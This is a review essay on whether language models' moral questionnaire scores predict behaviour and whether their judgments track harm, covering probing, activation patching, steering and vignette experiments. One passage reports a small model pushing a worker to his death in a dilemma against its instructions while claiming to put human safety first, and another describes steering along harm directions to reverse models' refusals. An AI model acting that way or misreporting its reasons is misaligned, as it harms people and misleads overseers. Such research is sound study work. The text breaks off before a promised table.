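The models' questionnaire scores for guardedness, or caution, had a correlation of −0.14 with people's ratings. Noise in the ratings does not explain the lack of a positive correlation. Their reliability was 0.62, so an error-free questionnaire could have correlated with them at up to √0.62, or 0.79. Claude Opus 4.6 scored far below the average model for guardedness on the questionnaire, but people rated it slightly above average.

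Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40 out of a possible maximum of about 0.56. But the confidence interval included zero, and the questionnaire score was almost unrelated to how many words a model wrote (0.12). Contreras estimates that a study would need about 50 models to confirm a correlation of 0.40. None of the five traits is a moral attribute, so the study shows only that a questionnaire can have good internal statistics and still predict behavior very poorly.

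It also gives a reason for caution about using models as judges. Questionnaire scores for responsiveness, which covers how far a model adapts to and engages with the user, correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but at 0.18 with people's. The difference was only just statistically significant. If it is real, a researcher who relied on model judges alone would conclude that the questionnaire predicted responsiveness well, when people's ratings show only a weak relationship.

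### Asking the model what it would do

Researchers sometimes compare a model's stated principles with its judgments of particular cases, because this is easier than observing behaviour. In 2024, José Luiz Nunes and colleagues asked whether GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 were "moral hypocrites" by comparing their answers on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire with their ratings of the Moral Foundations Vignettes. They reported that the models were fairly consistent within each test but contradicted themselves between the two. Jung and colleagues read the same study as showing reasonable validity and low reliability. Because rating vignettes is also a questionnaire task, the study did not test whether scores predict behaviour, and both models are long out of date.

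*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks models for their own decisions. In its scenarios, someone witnesses an assault, a burglary or a fraud, and the offender is anyone from a stranger to a family member. Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini, answered one of three questions about each case: "Is it right to report it?", "Do people report it?" or "Do you report it?"

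The models answered that reporting the offender was right in more than 90% of cases on average, and that they would do so about as often. They predicted that people would report the offender only about half the time, and less often when the offender was a friend or relative. A general tendency to answer "yes" cannot explain this pattern, since they often answered "no" about people.

Four annotators ranked 80 of the scenarios in much the same order as the models' predictions. But the annotators judged whether the witness *should* report the crime, so their agreement does not show that the predictions match what people actually do.

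*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* describes the third set of answers as the models' decisions, but the models had witnessed nothing and could not report anyone. Their answers to "Do you report it?" seem to repeat their judgments of what is right. If a researcher used that question to test behaviour, the models' moral judgments would predict the answers very well, but the result would show almost nothing about how the models behave.

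### Where the gap could come from

Jung and colleagues suggest that safety training may affect how models answer direct questions. Models learn to disagree with statements such as "Women are too easily offended", but a request for a reference letter does not trigger that response. This fits their finding that larger models within a family tended to score lower on racism but favour white users more in their recommendations. Size could also produce both results without safety training, because a larger model is more likely to recognise what a racism test measures and to know which parts of Chicago are wealthy. Gemma 3 1B showed almost no racial gap (0.01, against 2.89 for Llama 3.3 70B), perhaps because it did not know the neighbourhoods well enough to favour anyone.

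Safety training is less likely to explain a model's wrong answers about its own verbosity or originality. Contreras offers the broader explanation that post-training teaches a model how to describe itself without making its behaviour match the description.

The tasks and the tests may also measure different things. In one care dilemma, a pet dog has seriously injured a child, and advice to put the dog down counts as caring. Yet one of the questionnaire's care items is the statement that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do. In a loyalty dilemma, reporting a struggling colleague to the manager counts as loyal, whereas the whistleblowing study links loyalty with keeping quiet.

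The letters have a different problem. The list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter about Kelly would therefore contain more "female" words than an otherwise identical letter about Joseph, and the score would partly reflect how often a model uses pronouns.

A third possibility is that models differ too little in what they choose for any questionnaire to predict which of them will choose differently. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose between courses of action in 3,000 situations taken from Reddit, where each option expressed a different value, such as security or achievement. The models' overall preferences among the values were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.99 or 1.00 between every pair of models. Such a narrow range pulls correlations between questionnaire scores and choices towards zero,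 but would not by itself make them negative.

The remaining explanation is that no common attribute produces both the answers and the behaviour. Contreras provides the best evidence for this, because the questionnaire and the human ratings each showed stable differences between models, but the two sets of differences mostly did not match. The question is still open for moral attributes. The results of Jung and colleagues are a good reason not to use a care score to predict a model's advice, but their tasks are too crude to show that a model has no consistent concern for care.

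When a prompt assigns a personality to a model, the model's questionnaire scores and the social media posts it writes can shift in the same direction. This is some evidence that scores predict behaviour, but the prompt causes both shifts, so the result does not show that a model's default scores predict its default behaviour.

### People are inconsistent too

A defender of questionnaires can reply that attitudes predict single acts weakly in people as well. In a 1969 review, the psychologist Allan Wicker found that correlations between attitudes and acts were rarely above 0.30. Huang and colleagues compared scores on a values questionnaire with choices in the Reddit situations. Across the ten values, the correlation was 0.41 for 47 people and 0.32 for the models, a difference that means little with only ten values.

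Later psychologists answered Wicker by adding up many acts. A religious person may miss a service because of a cold, but over a year religious people attend more services, pray more and give more. Suppose an attitude correlates at *r* with each of *k* acts, and the acts correlate at *ρ* with one another. The attitude's correlation with the average of the acts is then

*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

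If a questionnaire score has a correlation of 0.2 with a single act (*r*), and acts have a correlation of 0.1 with each other (*ρ*), the score's correlation with the average of ten acts is 0.46, and with the average of fifty it is 0.58. Testing a questionnaire against one act therefore understates how well it predicts behavior across many acts.

This reply is weaker against Jung and colleagues than it seems, because their scores already combine 48 letters, 200 housing requests or dozens of dilemmas. The formula also only magnifies an existing correlation, so a correlation of zero stays at zero and a negative one becomes more negative. The reply does apply to the variety of the tasks. The housing requests share peculiarities, such as the need to know the neighbourhoods, and adding more requests would not average these out. A fairer test of a racism score would combine housing advice with,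 say, hiring decisions, stories and medical advice.

It would also need more models, because a study of 17 or 25 related models could easily miss a moderate correlation. Larger samples are possible. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a personality inventory to 244 models from 49 families. If models within a family behave much alike, the effective sample size is closer to 49, but 49 independent models would still usually be enough to detect a correlation of about 0.4.

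## Can the role of harm be tested inside the network?

In a human study, researchers cannot change how harmful an act seems without changing what participants read, which may also alter their other impressions of the act. With an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, researchers can keep the text the same and change the numbers the model computes from it. If some of those numbers represent perceived harm, and the model judges wrongness by harm, raising them should raise its wrongness ratings.

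A language model processes text in layers, and after each layer it has a long list of numbers, or vector, for every token. These numbers are the model's activations. Components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and the model computes its next word from the last token's vector. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list. Most studies assume that a concept such as harm corresponds to one direction or a few.

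### Probes show what information is present

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. To build one for harm, a researcher collects the activations for harmful and harmless stories and finds a weighted sum that separates them. If the probe also classifies new stories correctly, the activations contain information that distinguishes harmful stories from harmless ones. The weights define a direction in activation space.

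Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a probe for each of six moral foundations (the usual five plus liberty) in three small OLMo models. Each probe learned from 32 moral sentences and 32 neutral ones matched for topic and length. The probes' six directions were distinct but overlapped, with an average cosine of 0.26 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), compared with 0.013 for non-moral concepts. The common part might be morality, but Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that it could also be emotional charge.

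Probes also cannot show that the model uses the information they detect. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) identified ten attention heads in each of 14 models that affect moral verdicts. A probe trained on these heads' output could tell whether a phrase was about morality, prudence, manners, taste or evidence 83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A probe trained on ten randomly chosen heads also reached 83%, although those heads had much less effect on the verdicts.

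### Patching and the indirect effect

Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. The researcher runs the model on two inputs and saves the activations, then runs it on one input again, replacing some of its activations with those saved from the other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes activation patching as a practical application of causal mediation analysis, which Jesse Vig and colleagues brought to language models in 2020.

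Suppose a man pushes a stranger in two vignettes that are identical except for the injury. In one the stranger breaks an arm, and the model rates the act 6 for wrongness. In the other the stranger is unhurt, and the rating is 2. The researcher now copies the candidate harm activations from the injury run into the no-injury run, and the rating rises to 5:

total effect = 6 − 2 = 4

indirect effect = 5 − 2 = 3

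share carried by the copied activations = 3/4.

In the notation of mediation analysis, the indirect effect is

Y(no injury, M(injury)) − Y(no injury, M(no injury)).

A study based on ratings cannot measure the first term directly, because no participant reads the harmless version while seeing as much harm as in the other version. Researchers have to infer it from regressions. With patching, they can measure it by running the model. Since the researchers set M themselves, the result cannot be due merely to something else that affects both M and the rating.

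But M might not be harm. If the researcher copied the last token's entire vector from a late layer, the rating would probably rise all the way to 6, because the vector would already contain the verdict. A more informative patch changes only the part of the activations that lies along the candidate direction *v*:

*a*(new) = *a* + [(*a*′ − *a*) · *v*] *v*,

where *a* comes from the no-injury run, *a*′ comes from the injury run and *v* has length 1.

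The choice of inputs also affects the result. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) points out that the altered prompt essentially defines the task being studied. If the injury version also uses grimmer language, the patch may carry information about tone as well as injury. *Weight Patching* (2026) warns that results also depend on which output the researcher measures.

Researchers should also patch in the opposite direction. Copying the no-injury activations into the injury run might lower the rating only from 6 to 4, which would make the share a half instead of three quarters. The two directions can differ when the model can reach the same verdict in another way or has already computed it in an earlier layer. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found a similar asymmetry in Llama 3.1 8B. Patching in activations from a harmful request changed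 an internal measure of refusal by 0.142, but the reverse patch changed it by −0.014, which was indistinguishable from zero.

### Steering and its controls

Steering adds a direction *v* to the activations, *a*(new) = *a* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. It needs no second vignette, so researchers can apply it to any prompt. It shows that the direction can change the answer, but not that differences along it normally produce the answer.

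Whether researchers patch or steer, they need controls. In the example of the broken arm, they would repeat the intervention with

- a random direction and a change of the same size, because any large disturbance might alter a rating;
- a sentiment direction, built from pleasant and unpleasant texts without victims, such as descriptions of good and bad weather;
- the original harm direction but a non-moral question, such as how clumsy the push was.

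If the sentiment direction also raises the wrongness rating to 5, the "harm" activations may represent only unpleasantness. If the harm direction raises the clumsiness rating as much as the wrongness rating, it probably affects unfavourable judgments in general.

### Moral verdicts share their machinery with other verdicts

Liga and colleagues ran the most thorough test that includes non-moral judgments. They wrote pairs of contrasting phrases. Some pairs were moral, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others involved prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence, such as greeting or avoiding the host at a party. Five annotators rated the pairs without knowing their intended categories, and 227 pairs passed. Fourteen open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, then completed each phrase, with or without the word "morally" before the verdict. The researchers compared the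 probability of words like "acceptable" with that of words like "wrong".

The ten heads in each model had seemed specific to moral verdicts in an earlier search. On the new pairs, they accounted for the same share of the patching effect for moral verdicts as for verdicts about other norms (a ratio of 1.00, with a 97.5% confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.07). When the prompt included "morally", replacing the heads' output with its average removed 23% of the typical model's preference for the better version in moral pairs and 28% in pairs about other norms.

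The researchers also computed a steering direction from the non-moral norms alone. In all 14 models, it shifted moral verdicts, verdicts about other norms, and plain descriptions of good and bad things.

This direction looks a lot like the general badness *g* that can make a mediation analysis of ratings misleading. A researcher who looked for "harm" by comparing cruel acts with kind ones could easily find this direction instead of one specific to harm. Patching it would raise the wrongness rating, and the random-direction control would not reveal the mistake.

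A poorly matched control can make an effect look specific to morality when it may not be. In Llama 3.2 1B, 442 of the 512 attention heads had significantly larger effects on moral phrases than on neutral ones, but the neutral prompts also had different endings and answer words. Averaged over all heads, the effect was 2.25 times as large on moral phrases as on the neutral prompts, but only 1.03 times as large as on non-moral norms in the same format.

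A small effect specific to morality remained. In seven of the eight models tested, removing a direction associated with moral words weakened moral preferences by 2% to 11% and other preferences by less or not at all.

Liga and colleagues also compared driving off without fastening a child's seatbelt with driving off without fastening one's own. Neurons chosen for their response to moral phrases affected both verdicts about equally. These neurons may respond to the harm regardless of who suffers it, but the two phrases share almost all their words, so the neurons could be responding to the topic instead.

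### Directions for the moral foundations

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each of five foundations, they averaged the activations for about 200 vignettes and subtracted the average for breaches of social convention. They tested the resulting directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In the models with only pre-training, the gap between posts about a foundation and posts about social conventions was 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, so the two groups overlapped substantially.

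In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, steering along these directions raised the matching score on the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. But Yu and colleagues searched every layer for the steepest response that was close to a straight line, which made this result more likely. A direction that made the model agree more with any statement could also raise a care score.

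A further test is harder to explain by a general tendency to agree. Yu and colleagues steered the models along the difference between care and authority, then gave them a questionnaire about general values, scored relative to each model's average answer. Of 84 results, 64 went in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with about 42 expected by chance. Some of the outcomes were composites of others, so the 84 results are not independent. Self-described politics shifted as predicted in only four of the 14 models.

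Yu and colleagues take the separate directions as support for several distinct foundations rather than a single dimension of harm, but this doesn't follow. Stories about disloyalty and cruelty have different subjects, so a model could represent them differently and still condemn both because it represents both as harmful. Yu and colleagues list uncertainty about how the directions relate to dyadic morality as a limitation of the study.

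### Harm and the disposition to refuse

Because developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, a direction found by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones might represent the tendency to refuse rather than harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that the two are distinct. They gave models a harmless request and asked whether it could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that in a multilingual model, the direction for detecting harm was nearly unrelated to the change in activations that accompanies refusal, with a cosine of at most 0.10.

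The random-direction control weakens part of this evidence. In Reblitz-Richardson's study of refusal, steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5 14B's replies and 23% of Llama 3.1 8B's. In a repeat of the Llama experiment that used changes of matched size and a random direction for comparison, steering along the harm direction reversed none of the replies.

The same study comes closest to testing the role of harm inside a model. Reblitz-Richardson took 42 matched pairs of requests on which OLMo-3 7B reached opposite judgments and copied activations between the requests in each pair (a "patch"), but only along a limited number of directions related to moral content. The table shows how much of the effect of an unrestricted patch each restricted patch reproduced.

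| Moral directions copied | Effect on moral judgment | Effect on refusal |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Copying a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, while copying random directions had almost no effect. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model depends on a narrow harm signal, while moral judgment depends on broader moral content.

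The evidence for that contrast is still thin. One estimate of the gap between judgment and refusal was 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39. In Llama 3.1 8B there was little sign of a gap, since the restricted patch reproduced 0.79 of the effect on judgment and 0.85 of the effect on refusal. Both outcomes were also measured from the model's activations, not from ratings of how wrong an act is.

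No one seems to have directly tested whether harm causes a model's moral ratings. Zhao and colleagues changed a representation of harm but measured whether the model called a request harmful. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with general moral statements. Liga and colleagues measured verdicts on acts, but the components they changed are used in every kind of evaluation.

### When does a direction deserve the label "harm"?

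Researchers name a direction after the examples they used to find it. Harmful stories are usually also sadder, more violent and more often condemned than harmless ones, so a harm direction may represent any of these differences. In Llama 3.1 8B, Reblitz-Richardson compared sets of harm directions and sentiment directions with the moral directions that drove refusal. Sets of two and four harm directions captured 19% and 21% of these moral directions, while sentiment sets of the same sizes captured 14% and 24%. These results give little reason to prefer the label "harm" to "negative sentiment".

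Even the word "morally" can lead researchers to mislabel a feature. Liga and colleagues found internal features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. These features also responded strongly to "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally", which describes no moral act. Across the sets of features they tested, the response to such phrases was 70% to 99% as strong as the response to moral phrases.

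*The Pain Axis* (2026) shows how researchers can validate a label more carefully. It compares a "pain" direction with directions for fear, sadness and general negativity, and finds that a substantial part of it is distinct from fear and negativity. The direction responds to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering. It would therefore be a poor candidate for measuring perceived harm in a story about a stranger's broken arm, even though the label "pain" seems to fit.

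A single direction may also fail to capture every kind of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions can vary between risk categories. A direction derived from violent requests might miss the harm in fraud, and patching along it would then underestimate the role of harm in judgments of cheating.

### How far can an intervention be trusted?

Steering can push activations outside their normal range, so that the answer reflects a malfunction. Yu and colleagues checked for this with a general knowledge test. When the added vector was at most 20% of the typical size of the activations, steering with the foundation directions lowered no tested model's score by more than 2.25 percentage points. At 40%, one model's score fell by 5.2 points. Good performance on the test is reassuring, but it does not show that the model would ever produce such activations without steering.

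Patching copies values from a real run, but it can still create an unnatural combination. In the example of the broken arm, part of the network represents an injury while the text says that nobody was hurt. The model may respond to the contradiction instead of the harm.

The results may also depend on the answer format, just as ordinary ratings do. When Liga and colleagues had the models choose between two options labelled A and B, only six or seven of the 14 models were affected more by removing the ten heads than by removing any of the random sets. Liga and colleagues also gave the chatbots plain text to complete, without the usual chat format, so the findings may not describe how they answer users.

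Outsiders cannot run any of these experiments on a closed model without the developer's cooperation, because the developer does not release the parameters or activations. They can still change the vignettes they give to the model. *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024) lists closed models among the limitations of using language models in psychology. Findings from open models with a few billion parameters are at best a reason to expect something similar in a closed one.

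## What would justify saying that a model's judgments track harm?

Suppose a story says that a factory released a chemical into a river and that the chemical was harmless. A model rates the release 7 out of 10 for harm and 7 for wrongness. People who read the story rate its harm at 3 on average, because some of them doubt that the chemical was harmless. Whether the model's wrongness rating fits the harm depends on whether we take the harm to be the model's own rating of 7, the readers' average of 3, or the 0 implied by the story.

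### Three measures of harm

The model's own harm rating, here 7, comes closest to perceived harm in the theory of dyadic morality. But an act's general badness can raise both this rating and the wrongness rating.

People's harm ratings do not share the model's quirks, but they have a similar problem. If people rate sacrilege as harmful partly because they condemn it, a model could match their harm ratings just by learning what people condemn.

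A researcher can also use the damage stipulated in the story, such as one death or five. This gives the best evidence about cause and effect because the researcher can assign the damage at random. But it covers only what the story mentions, and readers may not believe it. The writer also has to decide what counts as damage, which is easy for a broken arm and harder for a humiliation.

### Four claims of increasing strength

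"Track" is ambiguous too. A study could be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments correlate with harm | Reliable wrongness ratings that rise with a separate measure of harm | No relation, even though both measures are reliable and the acts differ a lot in harm |
| Judgments change when harm changes and hold when it does not | Experiments that change the damage and other details independently | The verdict stays the same when the damage disappears, or a mere rewording moves it as much |
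| An internal representation of harm produces the judgments | Interventions on that representation that change verdicts while the text stays the same | Representations of unpleasantness have the same effect, or verdicts survive without the harm representation |
| Harm guides conduct as well | Tasks in which the model acts differently when its action would hurt someone, though nobody asks for a moral opinion | The model condemns the damage but does it anyway |

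The evidence for the claims about internal representations and conduct is thin. In their newest tests, Liga and colleagues found that part of the models' internal response that had looked specifically moral followed the subject of a phrase more than the moral standard. The claim about change is easier to test, because researchers only have to edit the text.

### A correlation of 0.95

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues, including Kurt Gray, known for his work on dyadic morality, compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.95, and it held across ages and genders, according to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, by Schröder and colleagues. The result seemed to suggest that models could replace human participants in some studies.

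The figure compares one set of moral ratings with another, so it does not show that either set tracked harm. A correlation of 0.95 is also easier to reach than it sounds. Schröder and colleagues had people rate thirty of these scenarios again, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Every average was either below −1.9 or above 2.3. A program that gave all the good acts one high score and all the bad acts one low score would correlate with these averages at about 0.99, even though it would rate whipping a pony the same as shaking a baby. GPT-4o-mini's correlation was also 0.99. The full set of 464 may contain more acts in the middle of the scale, which would make a high correlation harder to reach.

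A model's ratings can also correlate highly with people's and still differ greatly from them. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two OpenAI models with 940 people. The correlations were high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

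### Edits that remove the harm

Schröder and colleagues then tested whether ratings change when the meaning does. They altered a few words in each of the thirty scenarios, and 374 Americans rated either the original or the edited versions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur rated both. Centaur is a version of Llama further trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments. These five edits all reduce the damage:

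| Original → edited act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| Closing an elevator on an elderly neighbor → an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Shaking a baby until it has brain damage → a doll until it breaks | −3.49 → −1.62 | −4.00 → −3.46 |
| Leaving children in a hot car for two hours → two seconds | −3.35 → −1.87 | −3.90 → −3.65 |
| Lashing a pony with a whip → a blade of grass | −1.96 → −1.10 | −3.58 → −3.56 |
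| Setting traps for stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Across all thirty scenarios, the edits changed people's average ratings by 2.20 points, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42 and Centaur's by 1.25. The models' correlations with people fell from at least 0.97 on the original scenarios to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the edited ones. The instructions to both people and models stated that surprising words were not errors, so a model had no good reason to treat "mosquito" as one.

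For GPT-4o-mini, this is strong evidence against the claim about change, although the model did respond to the rats. It is weaker evidence about harm, because many of the other edits changed something other than harm. For example, one turned a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners into a campaign to free rightfully convicted ones. People also disagreed widely about the mosquito, so their average of 1.22 is not a correct answer. But a model's judgments can reflect that a mosquito loses less than a neighbor does without matching that average.

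All four models are old by late-2026 standards, and nobody seems to have repeated the thirty edits on current frontier models. Some indirect evidence suggests that newer models do better. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) used sets of claims that differ by only a few words. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your anniversary, but not because his brother has died. Adding emotional phrases to the claims made GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash reverse the order of reasonable and unreasonable claims in only 3% or 4% of the sets. That would be surprising if the models had ignored the few words that differed. However, these claims are more about what people deserve than about harm, and they come from a benchmark published in 2020, which the models may have seen in training.

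### Other things that move the verdict

A model might respond to the mood of a story instead of its harm. Saim and Jiang tested this with 4,678 disputed situations from Reddit, adding only an emotion to each. For example, someone buys a puppy from a breeder "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Positive emotions raised the acceptability ratings of Qwen3 8B, a small model, by 1.21 points on a seven-point scale, and negative emotions lowered them by 1.15. For GPT-5.1, the shifts were only +0.12 and −0.24.

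Some of these shifts may be reasonable. Remorse usually raised the models' acceptability ratings, perhaps because it shows the narrator recognises a wrong. Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show the models' pattern, but they had only four human annotators, whose average shifts for negative emotions ranged from −0.26 to +0.85.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, varied the context of 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. They stated the benefit of breaking it, described the suffering it would relieve more vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker. They averaged responses over question formats and answer orders. Most of the context changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

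Stating the benefit had the largest average effect on the models. Closeness to the victims had the largest effect on 132 people who judged 20 of the dilemmas (12 points, compared with 8 for the stated benefit). Replacing hostages with the decision-maker's family does not change how many people are in danger. If tracking harm meant that nothing else could affect a verdict, people's judgments would not track harm either.

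Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift their judgments as people did. GPT-4o-mini matched people's verdicts on 65% of the dilemmas, while OpenHermes, an older and smaller model, matched them on only 35%. Yet OpenHermes's shifts were closer to people's than GPT-4o-mini's were in two of the three contexts, with rank correlations of 0.52 and 0.61. With so few dilemmas, correlations below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance.

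The role harm plays in a plan can matter even when the amount of harm is fixed. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) wrote stories such as one about Noor, an architect whose renovation of a park temporarily deprives residents of it. The loss was either a means to the improvement or a side effect of it, and either avoidable or bound to happen anyway because of a city mandate. Eighty people first rated the harms and benefits, and their ratings did not differ noticeably between the means and side-effect versions.

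Another hundred people, GPT-4 and Claude 2 then judged the acts. The people and both models found an act less permissible when the harm was a means and when it was avoidable. The distinction between means and side effects is a rival to harm as an explanation of the judgments, since the residents lose the same thing in both cases. Avoidability is hardly a rival, because if the residents will lose the park anyway, Noor's decision does them no further damage.

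"Harm" can also mean either the total damage or the damage the agent inflicts directly. In *CORDA*, Singh and colleagues separated the two by giving 90 dilemmas to ten small and medium-sized models. All ten models diverted a trolley from five people towards one in more than 90% of runs. When saving the five meant pushing someone onto the tracks, nine of the ten did nothing in more than half the runs, even when the prompt told them to minimise total harm. A general preference for inaction cannot explain this contrast, because diverting the trolley is also an action.

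When given no instructions about priorities, nine models made choices that best fitted a ranking of avoiding direct harm above minimising total harm. A model with this ranking could be very sensitive to the harm an agent inflicts but less sensitive to the number of deaths, so a study should specify which kind of harm it means. Singh and colleagues caution that frontier models may behave differently and that trolley problems may be in the training data.

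### Imitation and unfamiliar cases

Pulling the lever and refusing to push are the usual human answers, so a model could have learned them from discussions of the trolley problem. In a *Nature* roadmap for evaluating moral competence, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) call this kind of difficulty the facsimile problem, meaning that a model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding.

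The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author of the article, told his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), that the remedy is to use questions models have not seen, with details researchers can swap, some morally relevant and some not. For example, lying to a spouse is usually fine if it keeps a surprise party secret, but the day of the week makes no moral difference.

An imitation's judgments would track harm if they responded correctly to the damage in every new case, whether or not the model understood anything. The facsimile problem therefore threatens the claim about change mainly in practice, because imitation may work only for cases close to the ones the model has learned from.

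Familiar tests cannot establish whether a model's judgments track harm, even when the wording is varied. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports 27,000 trials with altered versions of a published scenario about insider trading. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b never broke the rule against insider trading. They may reject insider trading however the scenario presents it, or their training may have taught them to recognise this scenario.

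Most vignettes also make the harm obvious, but in everyday situations it often isn't. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) asked six models to identify the morally relevant features of a situation, and had people compare the models' answers with laypeople's. On twelve published vignettes, four of the models did better than the laypeople. On twelve new vignettes that avoided morally loaded language and surrounded the relevant details with irrelevant ones, three models did worse than the laypeople and none did better.

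The gap was modest. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did worst, would win about 41% of its comparisons with the laypeople, according to the researchers' statistical model. The researchers also picked the best of several human answers to each vignette but used each model's first answer. But they did this in both experiments, so it doesn't explain why the models did worse on the new vignettes.

The same group later reached a more optimistic conclusion about newer models. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, list the relevant features of 1,000 vignettes. They then added distractions, such as irrelevant details or an unrelated conversation. The lists kept much the same meaning, with an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated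 vignettes.

This is good evidence that irrelevant material does not easily distract current models. But it does not repeat the earlier, harder experiment, because the researchers favored vignettes with strongly moral vocabulary, which that experiment had removed. They also point out that a model that gave generic answers would look perfectly stable. Stability counts in a model's favor only if the model also changes its answer when it should, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed even when a mosquito replaced the neighbor.

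### Do people's own reasons come after the verdict?

A defender of models could object that people don't reason from harm to a verdict either. As Saim and Jiang explain, Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that quick, emotional intuitions drive moral judgment and that reasoning mainly justifies it afterwards.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands that a model's stated reasons be the cause of its verdict, but it is also a reason not to take those reasons as evidence. In one *CORDA* dilemma, the prompt instructed Command-R 7B to put human safety above robot safety. The model chose to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four robots, and explained that minimising harm to humans was the highest priority.

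But the claim about change does not depend on stated reasons. An intuition can track harm even if the person cannot explain it, and people did change their ratings when the victim became a mosquito. Haidt's view may be a reason to overlook a model's poor explanations, but not its failure to change a verdict when the harm is removed.

### A worked design

A convincing test of the claim about change would vary harm separately from its main rivals, in stories that no model has seen. Suppose researchers write sixty stories. In one of them, Mara burns a heap of waste behind an apartment building without checking whether anyone is at home. Four things vary:

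- **Harm:** the smoke puts a tenant in hospital for two days, or the building is empty and the smoke hurts no one.
- **Norm violation:** the building's rules forbid fires in the yard, or they allow them.
- **Disgust:** the heap consists of rotting meat and used diapers, or of dry leaves.
- **Wording:** there are four phrasings, balanced for answer order and for whether the question asks if the act is wrong or acceptable.

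Each story has eight versions, one for each combination of harm, norm violation and disgust. Each version is phrased four ways, giving 32 prompts per story and 1,920 in total. Mara never checks whether anyone is at home, so the damage can vary between versions without changing what she knows or intends.

Before testing any model, the researchers ask people to rate the details, as Fränken and colleagues did. The hospital detail should seem much more harmful than the empty building, and the rotting meat should seem about as unpleasant as the hospital detail. People should also check any stories a model helps write, because GPT-4 often confused means with side effects when it generated the stories about Noor and others.

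The researchers then test six models from different families and analyse each one separately. They collect each rating in a fresh context and never ask about harm and wrongness in the same prompt. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) also uses separate prompts. To test whether a stated motive affects ratings, it compares a sentence about the motive with a neutral one, such as a statement that the act happened on a Tuesday afternoon. Adding a neutral sentence to Mara's story would be a useful control here, because it would show whether extra text alone changes the verdict.

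The effect of harm is simply

average wrongness of the harmful versions − average wrongness of the harmless versions.

The other details cancel out because each appears equally often on both sides. If the effect varies between stories with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, its standard error is 1.2/√60, or about 0.15. The 95% interval extends about 0.3 points on either side of the estimate.

The researchers should publish their predictions and thresholds before they collect any data. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) notes that even formatting can change a model's output dramatically, so someone who tried enough prompts could probably find one that gave the desired result. On a scale from 0 to 10, a model passes only if

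- the whole 95% interval for the effect of harm on wrongness lies above 0.5;
- harm raises wrongness by at least 0.5 points more than disgust does, again for the whole interval;
- the intervals for the neutral sentence and for the difference between any two phrasings lie entirely between −0.5 and 0.5.

The last condition is stricter than finding no significant difference, which could happen because the study was too small. Wu and Dreher used a similar test, with a margin of 0.20 points, to show that their models rated the physician's sense of duty almost identically in two versions of the whistleblowing study. The margins of 0.5 here are examples, and a pilot study with people could help set better ones.

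The table shows invented results for two models. Each number is the change in the average rating.

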